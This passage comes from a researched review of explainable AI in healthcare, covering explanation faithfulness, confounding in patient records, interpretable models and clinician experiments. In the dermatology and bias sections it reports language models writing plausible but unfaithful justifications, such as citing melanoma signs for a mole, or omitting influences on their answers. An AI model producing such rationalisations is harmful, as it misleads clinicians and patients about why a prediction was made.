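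The result depends on whether GPT-4o removed each piece of information without changing the others. One sentence calls the patient both alert and anorexic, so an edit that changed both facts would exaggerate the effect of her mental status. Matton and colleagues report that the edits were generally good but contained some errors, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. Claude's faithfulness score on this one question was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so the overall score is much less certain than the striking omission suggests.

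Explanations can also score fairly well for faithfulness while rarely mentioning something that influenced the answers. In a separate test on social bias, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was "generally incompetent". Its explanations scored 0.72 for faithfulness but mentioned the men's wealth only 2% of the time, even though wealth had a causal effect of 0.28 on its answers. The score was fairly high because the explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect. Matton and colleagues therefore recommend examining both the score and the concepts that the explanations leave out.

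All three models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how faithful current models' explanations are. The test needs no access to a model's internals, so a hospital could run it on whatever model it uses.

### How often clinical studies check their explanations

Many medical researchers publish explanations without testing whether they are true to the model. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 review by Salih and colleagues of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. In 43% of the studies, the researchers did not validate their explanations. Another 37% only compared them with the medical literature, and 11% involved clinical experts. Agreement with the literature or experts is evidence of plausibility. Only 11% used statistical tests or substitute measures, such as removing the highlighted features,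 which can provide evidence about faithfulness.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) looked for studies that had tested explanations with users. Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last round of screening, 84 had no user study, and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. These proportions don't apply to medical research in general, because earlier rounds had selected papers that seemed to include such a test. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also note that most evaluations measure users' understanding, trust and performance. A study can report good results on all three without checking whether the explanation was true to the model.

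## What an attribution says about a patient

An explanation that passes every test of faithfulness accurately describes how the model computed a patient's score, but a doctor can learn about the illness from it only to the extent that the model has. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, gives the hypothetical example of a sepsis alarm to which low blood pressure contributed most. The explanation shows only that the low reading raised the score. A doctor may well conclude that sepsis made the patient's blood pressure drop, which could be true but doesn't follow from the explanation. The post also describes two brain scans that a model correctly classified as cancerous. The explanation highlights the tumour on one scan and the eyeball on the other, though the eyeball certainly didn't cause the cancer and only affected the classification.

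An eyeball is an obvious mistake, but mistakes are harder to recognize in a patient's record because most features there have some medical meaning and a doctor can think of a reason for almost any of them.

### Treatment hidden in the records

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned if-then rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this pattern was in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

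Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, that 5% of those with asthma die when treated in intensive care, and that 20% of them would die at home. A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for a typical patient with asthma, and a faithful explanation shows that asthma lowered the predicted risk. If the hospital sends this patient home because the predicted risk is low, the patient's risk of death rises to 20%.

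Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those with asthma would also have received intensive care. The asthma rule would even improve the measured accuracy. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore considers such a model good for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict who will die under the care patients now receive, but a hospital deciding on treatment needs to know who would die without that care.

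The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment.

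An attribution could have helped here. For a patient with asthma, a faithful explanation of the network's score would probably have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But someone would have had to look at such a patient and question that result. Some cases are less obvious. When Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 patients from the project, it also lowered the predicted risk for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say that this needs further investigation.

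### Tests that record a doctor's suspicion

A laboratory value is in the record because someone decided to order the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study how well that decision predicts survival three years later. For 233 of 272 kinds of test, having had the test was associated with survival, whatever the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. Most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

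The white blood cell count shows how timing can outweigh the result:

| Result | When the doctor ordered the test | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

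Doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried. Agniel and colleagues compared how well timing and results predicted survival for 210 kinds of test that patients had taken at least twice. For 174 of these, timing, results or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of those 174.

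The models were deliberately simple, each using one kind of test and no diagnoses or drugs. Adding diagnoses might reduce the contribution of timing. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test may reflect a little biology. Even so, the pattern is too widespread to ignore, and other studies point the same way. In Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), *Hidden in plain sight*, surgical patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical status had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest.

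An attribution can make a doctor's decision look like a fact about the patient's body. In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, which partly reflects kidney function, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who seem healthy. A bar labelled "blood urea nitrogen = 0" would look like evidence of healthy kidneys, although nobody had tested them. Heart rate had the same problem. It was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and the data contained no values between 40 and 120.

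Replacing the missing values with estimates may not solve this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses a neural network to fill the gaps in 39 blood measurements, but acknowledges that its prediction model can still partly recover which tests doctors had ordered.

Agniel and colleagues don't want researchers to discard this information, since a test order at 4 am reflects a physician's judgement that may not be recorded anywhere else. But using it ties the model to one hospital's habits. If the hospital began running the same blood test on every inpatient overnight, a 4 am order would no longer mean that a doctor was worried, yet the model would still treat it as a sign of danger.

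### A feature that only cancels noise

A model can also have good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the illness. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two measurements:

X1 = signal + noise

X2 = noise

The signal is 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for those without it. X2 is independent of the disease, so a model that has only X2 can do no better than guess. But X1 − X2 equals the signal, so a good model will compute this difference.

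A patient with a signal of 1 and a noise of 2 has an X1 of 3 and an X2 of 2. With a baseline of 0, the average of each measurement, Shapley values with independent replacement, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all attribute +3 to X1 and −2 to X2. These attributions correctly add up to the score of 1. A doctor could easily take the −2 to mean that a high X2 is evidence against the disease.

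Conditional replacement does not fix this. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the Shapley values become about 0.82 for X1 and 0.18 for X2, so X2 now seems to be evidence for the disease.

Statisticians call a feature like X2 a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also changes with age, so a model can predict better by subtracting the part that age accounts for. Age then receives an attribution, although older people are no more likely to have the disease.

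Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test against the doctor's instructions. They assume that

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + random variation

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 125 then gives a 99.8% probability of diabetes if the patient ate no carbohydrates. If the carbohydrate intake was 100, breakfast alone accounts for the reading, and the probability is below 0.01%. Shapley values therefore show a large breakfast lowering the probability of diabetes. That is sound reasoning about the test result, but a patient who took it as advice about diet would be badly misled.

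Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should give a feature a non-zero attribution only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They list many methods that violate this condition, including LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. Tests that delete features don't reveal the problem, because deleting a feature can make the model's predictions worse even if the feature isn't associated with the outcome.

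The −2 is correct about the program. Entering 0 instead of 2 for X2 raises the score from 1 to 3, and a hospital tracing a typing error needs to know that. But Haufe and colleagues argue that people want explanations for other purposes, such as comparing a model's reasons with medical knowledge or checking whether it relies on a patient's sex. For these purposes, an attribution that is correct about the program can mislead. A doctor who compared the −2 with medical knowledge might reject a model that makes no errors, and a model may include sex only to remove differences between men and women from another measurement.

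If the noise itself changed, X1 and X2 would change by the same amount and the score would stay the same. X2 affects the score only if someone edits its column in the record without changing X1.

One of several corrections, which Haufe proposed with other colleagues in 2014 for linear models, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two vary together. In the example, this gives 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to single predictions of nonlinear models. But an explanation that gives X2 zero would not help the hospital find the typing error.

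Looking at features one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose a disease affects only people with exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs independently in half the population. Neither variant alone predicts the disease, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore keep the Shapley formula and change how it treats the other features. They calculate what would happen if someone set those features to given values, instead of observing them. Breakfast then gets no credit in the diabetes example. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which patient data alone generally cannot provide.

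### Lowering the score without lowering the risk

A patient who learns that a feature raised the score will probably ask whether to change it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Shapley values with independent replacement show how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. Using them for causal reasoning assumes that each feature can be changed independently of the others, which is often impossible in a person. Losing weight, for example, may also change a patient's blood pressure and blood sugar.

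Even if an attribution correctly predicts how changing a feature would change the model's score, the patient's actual risk may not change with it. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7. A drug that lowered the temperature to 38 °C would remove that increase whether or not it treated the infection. Similarly, if a model predicts survival from the hour of a blood count, waiting until the afternoon to order the test would raise the predicted chance of survival, but, as Agniel and colleagues remark, no clinician would delay a test to help a patient survive.

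Lundberg and colleagues made a similar leap. Prescience's predictions depend partly on settings that anaesthetists control, so they suggested that many cases of low blood oxygen might be preventable. But an anaesthetist may have chosen a setting because the patient was already in difficulty. Changing it would then lower the predicted risk but might make the patient worse.

Explanations of decisions have the same limitation. A rejected borrower who wants only the loan may be satisfied with a change that moves the score across the threshold. But the bank also cares whether the borrower will repay, and a patient cares only about their actual health. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the real outcome. They cite a proof that finding changes that improve the real outcome generally requires complete knowledge of the causal structure, which researchers rarely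 have. A doctor can use an attribution to pick a treatment worth testing, but needs a trial or other evidence about causes to find out whether the treatment works.

### Models with terms that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organizations should replace black boxes for these decisions with models that people can read directly. If an explanation matched a black box completely, she reasons, nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while relying on different features. For example, it might attribute a prediction of reoffending to race when the model used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

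This argument is strongest against surrogates that imitate a model over many inputs. It is weaker against a minimal removal set, which shows only that removing certain features changes one prediction. This is easy to check by removing them and running the model again.

The model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia data is a good example of the alternative. It has the form

log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

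Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature changes the risk, and each fⱼₖ is a coloured grid for two features that interact. The model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. To explain one patient's score, a doctor finds the patient's value on each graph and adds up the contributions. Being 86 years old, for instance, adds 0.35 to the score, which would raise a 10% risk to 13.6%.

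These numbers are the steps of the calculation, so they are necessarily faithful to it. If the model had no pair terms, they would also equal the Shapley values in log-odds with independent replacement, because the software shifts each curve to average zero over the training patients. With pair terms, the model shows each interaction separately. The triage score already has this form, and its 0.4 for "chest" and "pain" together would appear as a separate term instead of being divided between the two words.

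Critics of readable models usually object that they are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data with meaningful features, such as most tables. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

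| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs matches or beats both collections of trees. The table doesn't include the neural networks of the 1990s, but they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model.

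In a more recent comparison, a simpler model predicted slightly less well than a black box. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, predicted falls among 245,614 people over 50 in Scotland. They measured the C-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the person who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk. A standard Cox model, which uses a weighted sum of features, scored 0.805, and a random forest scored 0.820. They then used SHAP to find curved effects and interactions in the forest. Adding these to the Cox model raised its score to 0.815.

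The improved Cox model recovered two-thirds of the difference, but it has 36 features and 221 interactions. Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, so few doctors could take in the whole model. On a smaller set of 686 breast cancer patients, the improved Cox model scored higher than the forest (0.687 against 0.673), but the test set had only about 137 patients, so this could easily be chance.

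Rudin's case is weaker for text and images. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. With text, even the simplest model may be too large to read, as Martens and Provost's linear classifier of web pages was. The same is true of models built on large tables. The additive model for hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. An interpretable model of this size still needs explanations of single predictions, although they are easy to compute exactly.

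*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Rudin proposed a rule for such cases. Nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The hospital or company that wants the black box would have to prove this. The rule doesn't define "similarly accurate", so in the Scottish study the outcome would depend on whether 0.815 is close enough to 0.820.

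A readable model can also mislead in all the ways described above. Logistic regression, the if-then rules and the additive model all learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The formula X1 − X2 is easy to read, but its weights of 1 and −1 don't show that X2 is unrelated to the disease. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their graphs as showing causes. The curve for age jumps at 67, perhaps because people's health insurance or habits changed when they retired, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treated older patients differently or the data contained few of them.

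A readable model lets a doctor find the asthma term once, without waiting for a patient whose prediction reveals it, and set it to zero or make it positive. But the repair might not last if the model is retrained. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining changes the graphs of correlated features. If a hospital deleted asthma from its data and retrained the model, part of the same misleading effect could shift to chronic lung disease.

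## Experiments with clinicians

Even an interpretable model helps patients only through the decisions of the clinicians who use it. Researchers who test explanations on clinicians measure four outcomes: whether clinicians like the explanation, trust the system, follow its advice, and make the right decision. An explanation can improve the first three and worsen the fourth. For example, a doctor may find a chart of Shapley values clear, trust the system more because of it, and then accept a wrong prediction that they would otherwise have rejected.

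The patient depends on the fourth outcome, which is the hardest to measure. To measure it, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong, and a comparison group that receives the same advice without the explanation. The test of Prescience had no such group.

### Which formats clinicians like

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a planned warning system for patients with chronic heart failure. A model had used seven clinical measurements to predict the risk that one patient's condition would soon worsen. The researchers explained this prediction with a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and an anchor.

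Most of the professionals preferred SHAP because they found the chart intuitive. They valued the counterfactual explanation because it suggested possible actions, although Haas and colleagues warn against reading treatment steps directly from it. The professionals considered the anchor too superficial, possibly because it is designed to leave out every feature that the decision doesn't need. Haas and colleagues recommend a quick overview, with further detail for those who want it.

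SHAP also did best in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, where ten clinicians compared explanations of predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to go into hospital. According to Haas and colleagues, the clinicians liked its simplicity. Both studies had too few participants to establish what clinicians in general prefer.

People may also be judging the presentation rather than the method. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with removing one feature at a time, in a study of members of the public and medical students. Participants reported understanding and trusting single removal more. But when the researchers took format into account, single removal had an advantage only when it was written as text and SHAP was drawn as a chart. They concluded that format often matters more than content. A hospital could write Shapley values as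 a sentence or draw single removals as bars, so a preference for one format is a weak reason to choose a method.

Clinicians may not mind much if two explanation methods disagree. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. They looked at two cases in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate, with explanations of each prediction from two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. Such differences did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate.

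That is a more relaxed attitude than Krishna and colleagues found among data scientists, and it makes sense for someone who only needs to know which patient to visit. But the interviews used only correct predictions, so they don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations at the bedside, where they don't know in advance whether an alert is accurate.

Many evaluations only ask clinicians to rate explanations. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions. The researchers warn that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

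### How far clinicians move towards the advice

To measure whether people follow advice, researchers can ask for a decision before and after the advice appears. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the model's answer that the person moves. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, calculate it as

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

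Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, the model recommends 6, and the surgeon then orders 4. The weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. A surgeon who stays at 2 has a weight of 0, and one who changes to 6 has a weight of 1. If the surgeon's original plan equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave that case out.

The formula for weight of advice does not include the correct number of units. Moving to 4 units is an improvement if the patient needs 6 and a mistake if the patient needs 2, but the weight of advice is 0.5 in either case.

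*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used this measure with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written patient cases, then saw the system's advice and could change their answers. The advice came in three versions: the result only, the result with a SHAP explanation, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each clinician used all three, in an order that varied between clinicians so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one version.

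| Average | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, senior staff | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60 | 69 | 73 |

The 63 clinicians' average weight of advice was about 0.5 with the result only, about 0.6 with SHAP and nearly 0.75 with the clinical interpretation. Trust, satisfaction and usability rose in the same order. Satisfaction is the least informative of these measures because its questions are about an explanation, and the result-only version had none.

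Clinicians who trusted the system more also tended to follow it more, but trust and weight of advice did not always rise together. Among clinicians in surgical departments, the average trust score rose from 25 to 31, but weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.50 with SHAP and 0.58 with the interpretation, differences that could be due to chance. In the emergency department, weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. A researcher measuring only trust would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well in both groups.

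The weights of advice don't measure whether the clinicians ordered more suitable amounts of blood. Following the system's advice more closely would have helped if the advice was good, but being equally persuaded by bad advice would do harm.

The third version also differs from the second in both format and content, since it presents the explanation in words and adds medical information that a list of Shapley values lacks. Clinicians may have moved further because they found text easier to read, because the interpretation gave a medical reason for the dose, or because two arguments are more persuasive than one. A fourth version, with the clinical interpretation but no SHAP, would have shown whether the Shapley values added anything to the interpretation.

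Explanations don't always make clinicians follow advice more closely. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians each made rapid triage decisions about 59 patients. They estimated the probability of survival, saw a system's estimate, and could then revise their own. An explanation accompanied the advice about half the time. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. In at least a quarter of the evaluations in each condition, the physicians did not move towards the advice at all.

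The physicians had at most four hours for all 59 patients, and the median time they spent on each fell from 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last. Explanations may have had little effect because the physicians had little time to read them. Some physicians may also have found reasons to doubt the advice, which would lower the weight of advice even if the explanations worked as intended.

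### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. It weakens a common argument for explanations as a safeguard, which is that a doctor who can see that a model has used a bad reason will reject its prediction.

Jabbour and colleagues tested the safeguard in a 2023 *JAMA* study. Clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure with help from sound models and deliberately biased ones. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps, which explain a prediction by colouring the parts of the image that influenced it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the heatmaps did not eliminate this effect.

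The result applies more directly to heatmaps than to explanations in general. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but not which feature of that part mattered. If it highlights the lower part of a lung, a doctor who already suspects pneumonia can take this as support, even though the prediction may have depended on something irrelevant in the same place. A list that named a patient's age as the main reason for a diagnosis of pneumonia might be easier to challenge, but the heatmap experiment didn't test whether clinicians would challenge it.

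*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured the harm from wrong advice and tried a different remedy, withholding some of the model's predictions. On cases where the model was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own, 53% when they saw its predictions, and 62% when the system withheld them. But withholding predictions led clinicians to miss more diagnoses, perhaps because some took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

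Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking to test whether doctors look at explanations when advice seems dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room, with a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of up to six simulated patients with sepsis, they chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation, which the researchers had made either safe or unsafe, and the doctors could change their doses.

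The screen also displayed four explanations at once: similar cases from the training data, a comparison of the expected value of different treatments, the predicted mortality, and the importance of each feature. Because the AI was fictional, the explanations did not describe a real model, and the experiment measured only how the doctors responded to them.

Special glasses recorded where the doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, so they did notice that something was odd. It settled on the explanations an average of 94 and 75 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors. But that difference is an increase of about 25%, and they acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference reliably. The number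 of looks also doesn't measure how much the doctors used an explanation, since one glance might be enough to reject a recommendation and a long look might mean confusion.

The doctors rated explanations in general as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their usefulness ratings for specific types of explanation did not correlate with how often they had looked at them, for any of the four types.

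The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.04 after safe advice. Their final fluid doses were about as close to unsafe advice as to safe advice, with average differences of 155 and 171 millilitres per hour respectively. These differences also depend on how extreme the researchers had made each recommendation. Doctors also varied widely in how much fluid they would have given before seeing any advice, which may have made an unsafe dose harder to recognize.

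*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a similar pattern in a simulated intensive-care unit. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but not all of them, and they paid no more visual attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Encouragement from a human colleague persuaded a minority to follow an unsafe recommendation.

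### Explanations written by language models

A bar chart or heatmap takes some skill to interpret, but a language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of this kind with other explanations and with predictions without explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

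In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training used an AI's predictions to help judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

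Without AI, they were right about 69.7% of the photographs. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with AI:

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the largest effect both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It made people more likely to follow the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. This is not visible in the overall column because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

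A separate image classifier made the predictions and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for them, so the texts did not describe how the classifier had reached its answers. When the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as having the usual warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape. It rarely invented features, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A reader without medical training had little chance of noticing this.

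In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors tried to name the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. This task was much harder, and without AI their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The increase was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

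Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them from wrong advice. That may be true, but the doctors were right about only one photograph in nine without the AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also often failed to rank the AI's correct suggestions first. The AI was right about 79% of the photographs, but the doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right only about a third of the time with its help. When the researchers counted all three diagnoses that each doctor could list, accuracy rose from 16.1% without the AI to about 60% with it, so the doctors often included the AI's suggestion lower on their lists.

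To separate expertise from difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. They also counted the "deferential" people in each group, meaning those who were right only when the AI was right. That label can be misleading on a task this hard. A doctor who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of being wrong about both of two photographs, and would then count as deferential.

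The written explanations did have one clear benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI. When doctors saw the AI's answer and the written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, although average final accuracy was about the same in either order.

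Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's output as a short answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The last two columns of the table show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was "right" (both its diagnosis and its explanation were correct) and when it was "wrong" (neither was correct).

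| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step argument produced a statistically significant gain, which was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this gain to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and override mistakes. The last column supports that explanation only when the step-by-step argument is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the step-by-step argument as with the short answer, so the extra reasoning did not help them catch more errors.

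Part of the advantage arose because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when prompted to reason step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for whether the output was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which the three outputs were all right or all wrong, the format had no significant benefit. That comparison left out the cases where the outputs differed most, so it may have been too small to detect a real effect.

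The quality of the explanation made little difference to whether clinicians agreed with a diagnosis. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for wrong reasons, radiologists who saw its step-by-step argument still agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time. This helped their accuracy, but it suggests they were judging the diagnosis more than the argument. *AI Consilium* describes a related result by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

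### Why the results differ

Some of these results look contradictory, but the experiments gave different people different tasks, and they did not all compare the same things.

The task determines whether a reader can check an explanation. A radiologist can compare a written claim about a liver mass with the scan, and an anaesthetist can check on the monitor whether the volume of a patient's breaths has fallen. It is much harder to check whether a kidney value should have added 0.3 to a risk score, because no measurement of the patient would show this. Explanations that point to checkable facts are therefore more likely to expose errors than those that only divide a score among the input features.

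Expertise also affects what a reader can check. One of the Australian nurses thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. But in the skin study, the people with the least training gained most from written explanations when the AI was right and lost most when it was wrong. Junior staff may well also be the least able to recognize a bad explanation.

A persuasive explanation can help or harm people's decisions, depending on how accurate the model is. In the melanoma experiment, the written explanation added 4.8 points to the benefit of a right prediction and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the explanation would reduce people's overall accuracy with any model that was right less than about 58% of the time. The model in the experiment was right 83% of the time, but it might be less accurate at a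 hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. Overall accuracy also doesn't reflect that mistaking a melanoma for a mole is worse than the reverse.

Some studies, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, included only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that makes people follow correct advice will make them more accurate, so the improvement reported in the strep throat study could come from persuasion alone. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice would have different consequences.

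Finally, the benefit attributed to an explanation depends on what the comparison group saw. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a map of the influential parts of the image. The explanation added only 0.8 points of the 6.0-point improvement over no AI, and that 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, researchers could have attributed the whole improvement to the explanation.

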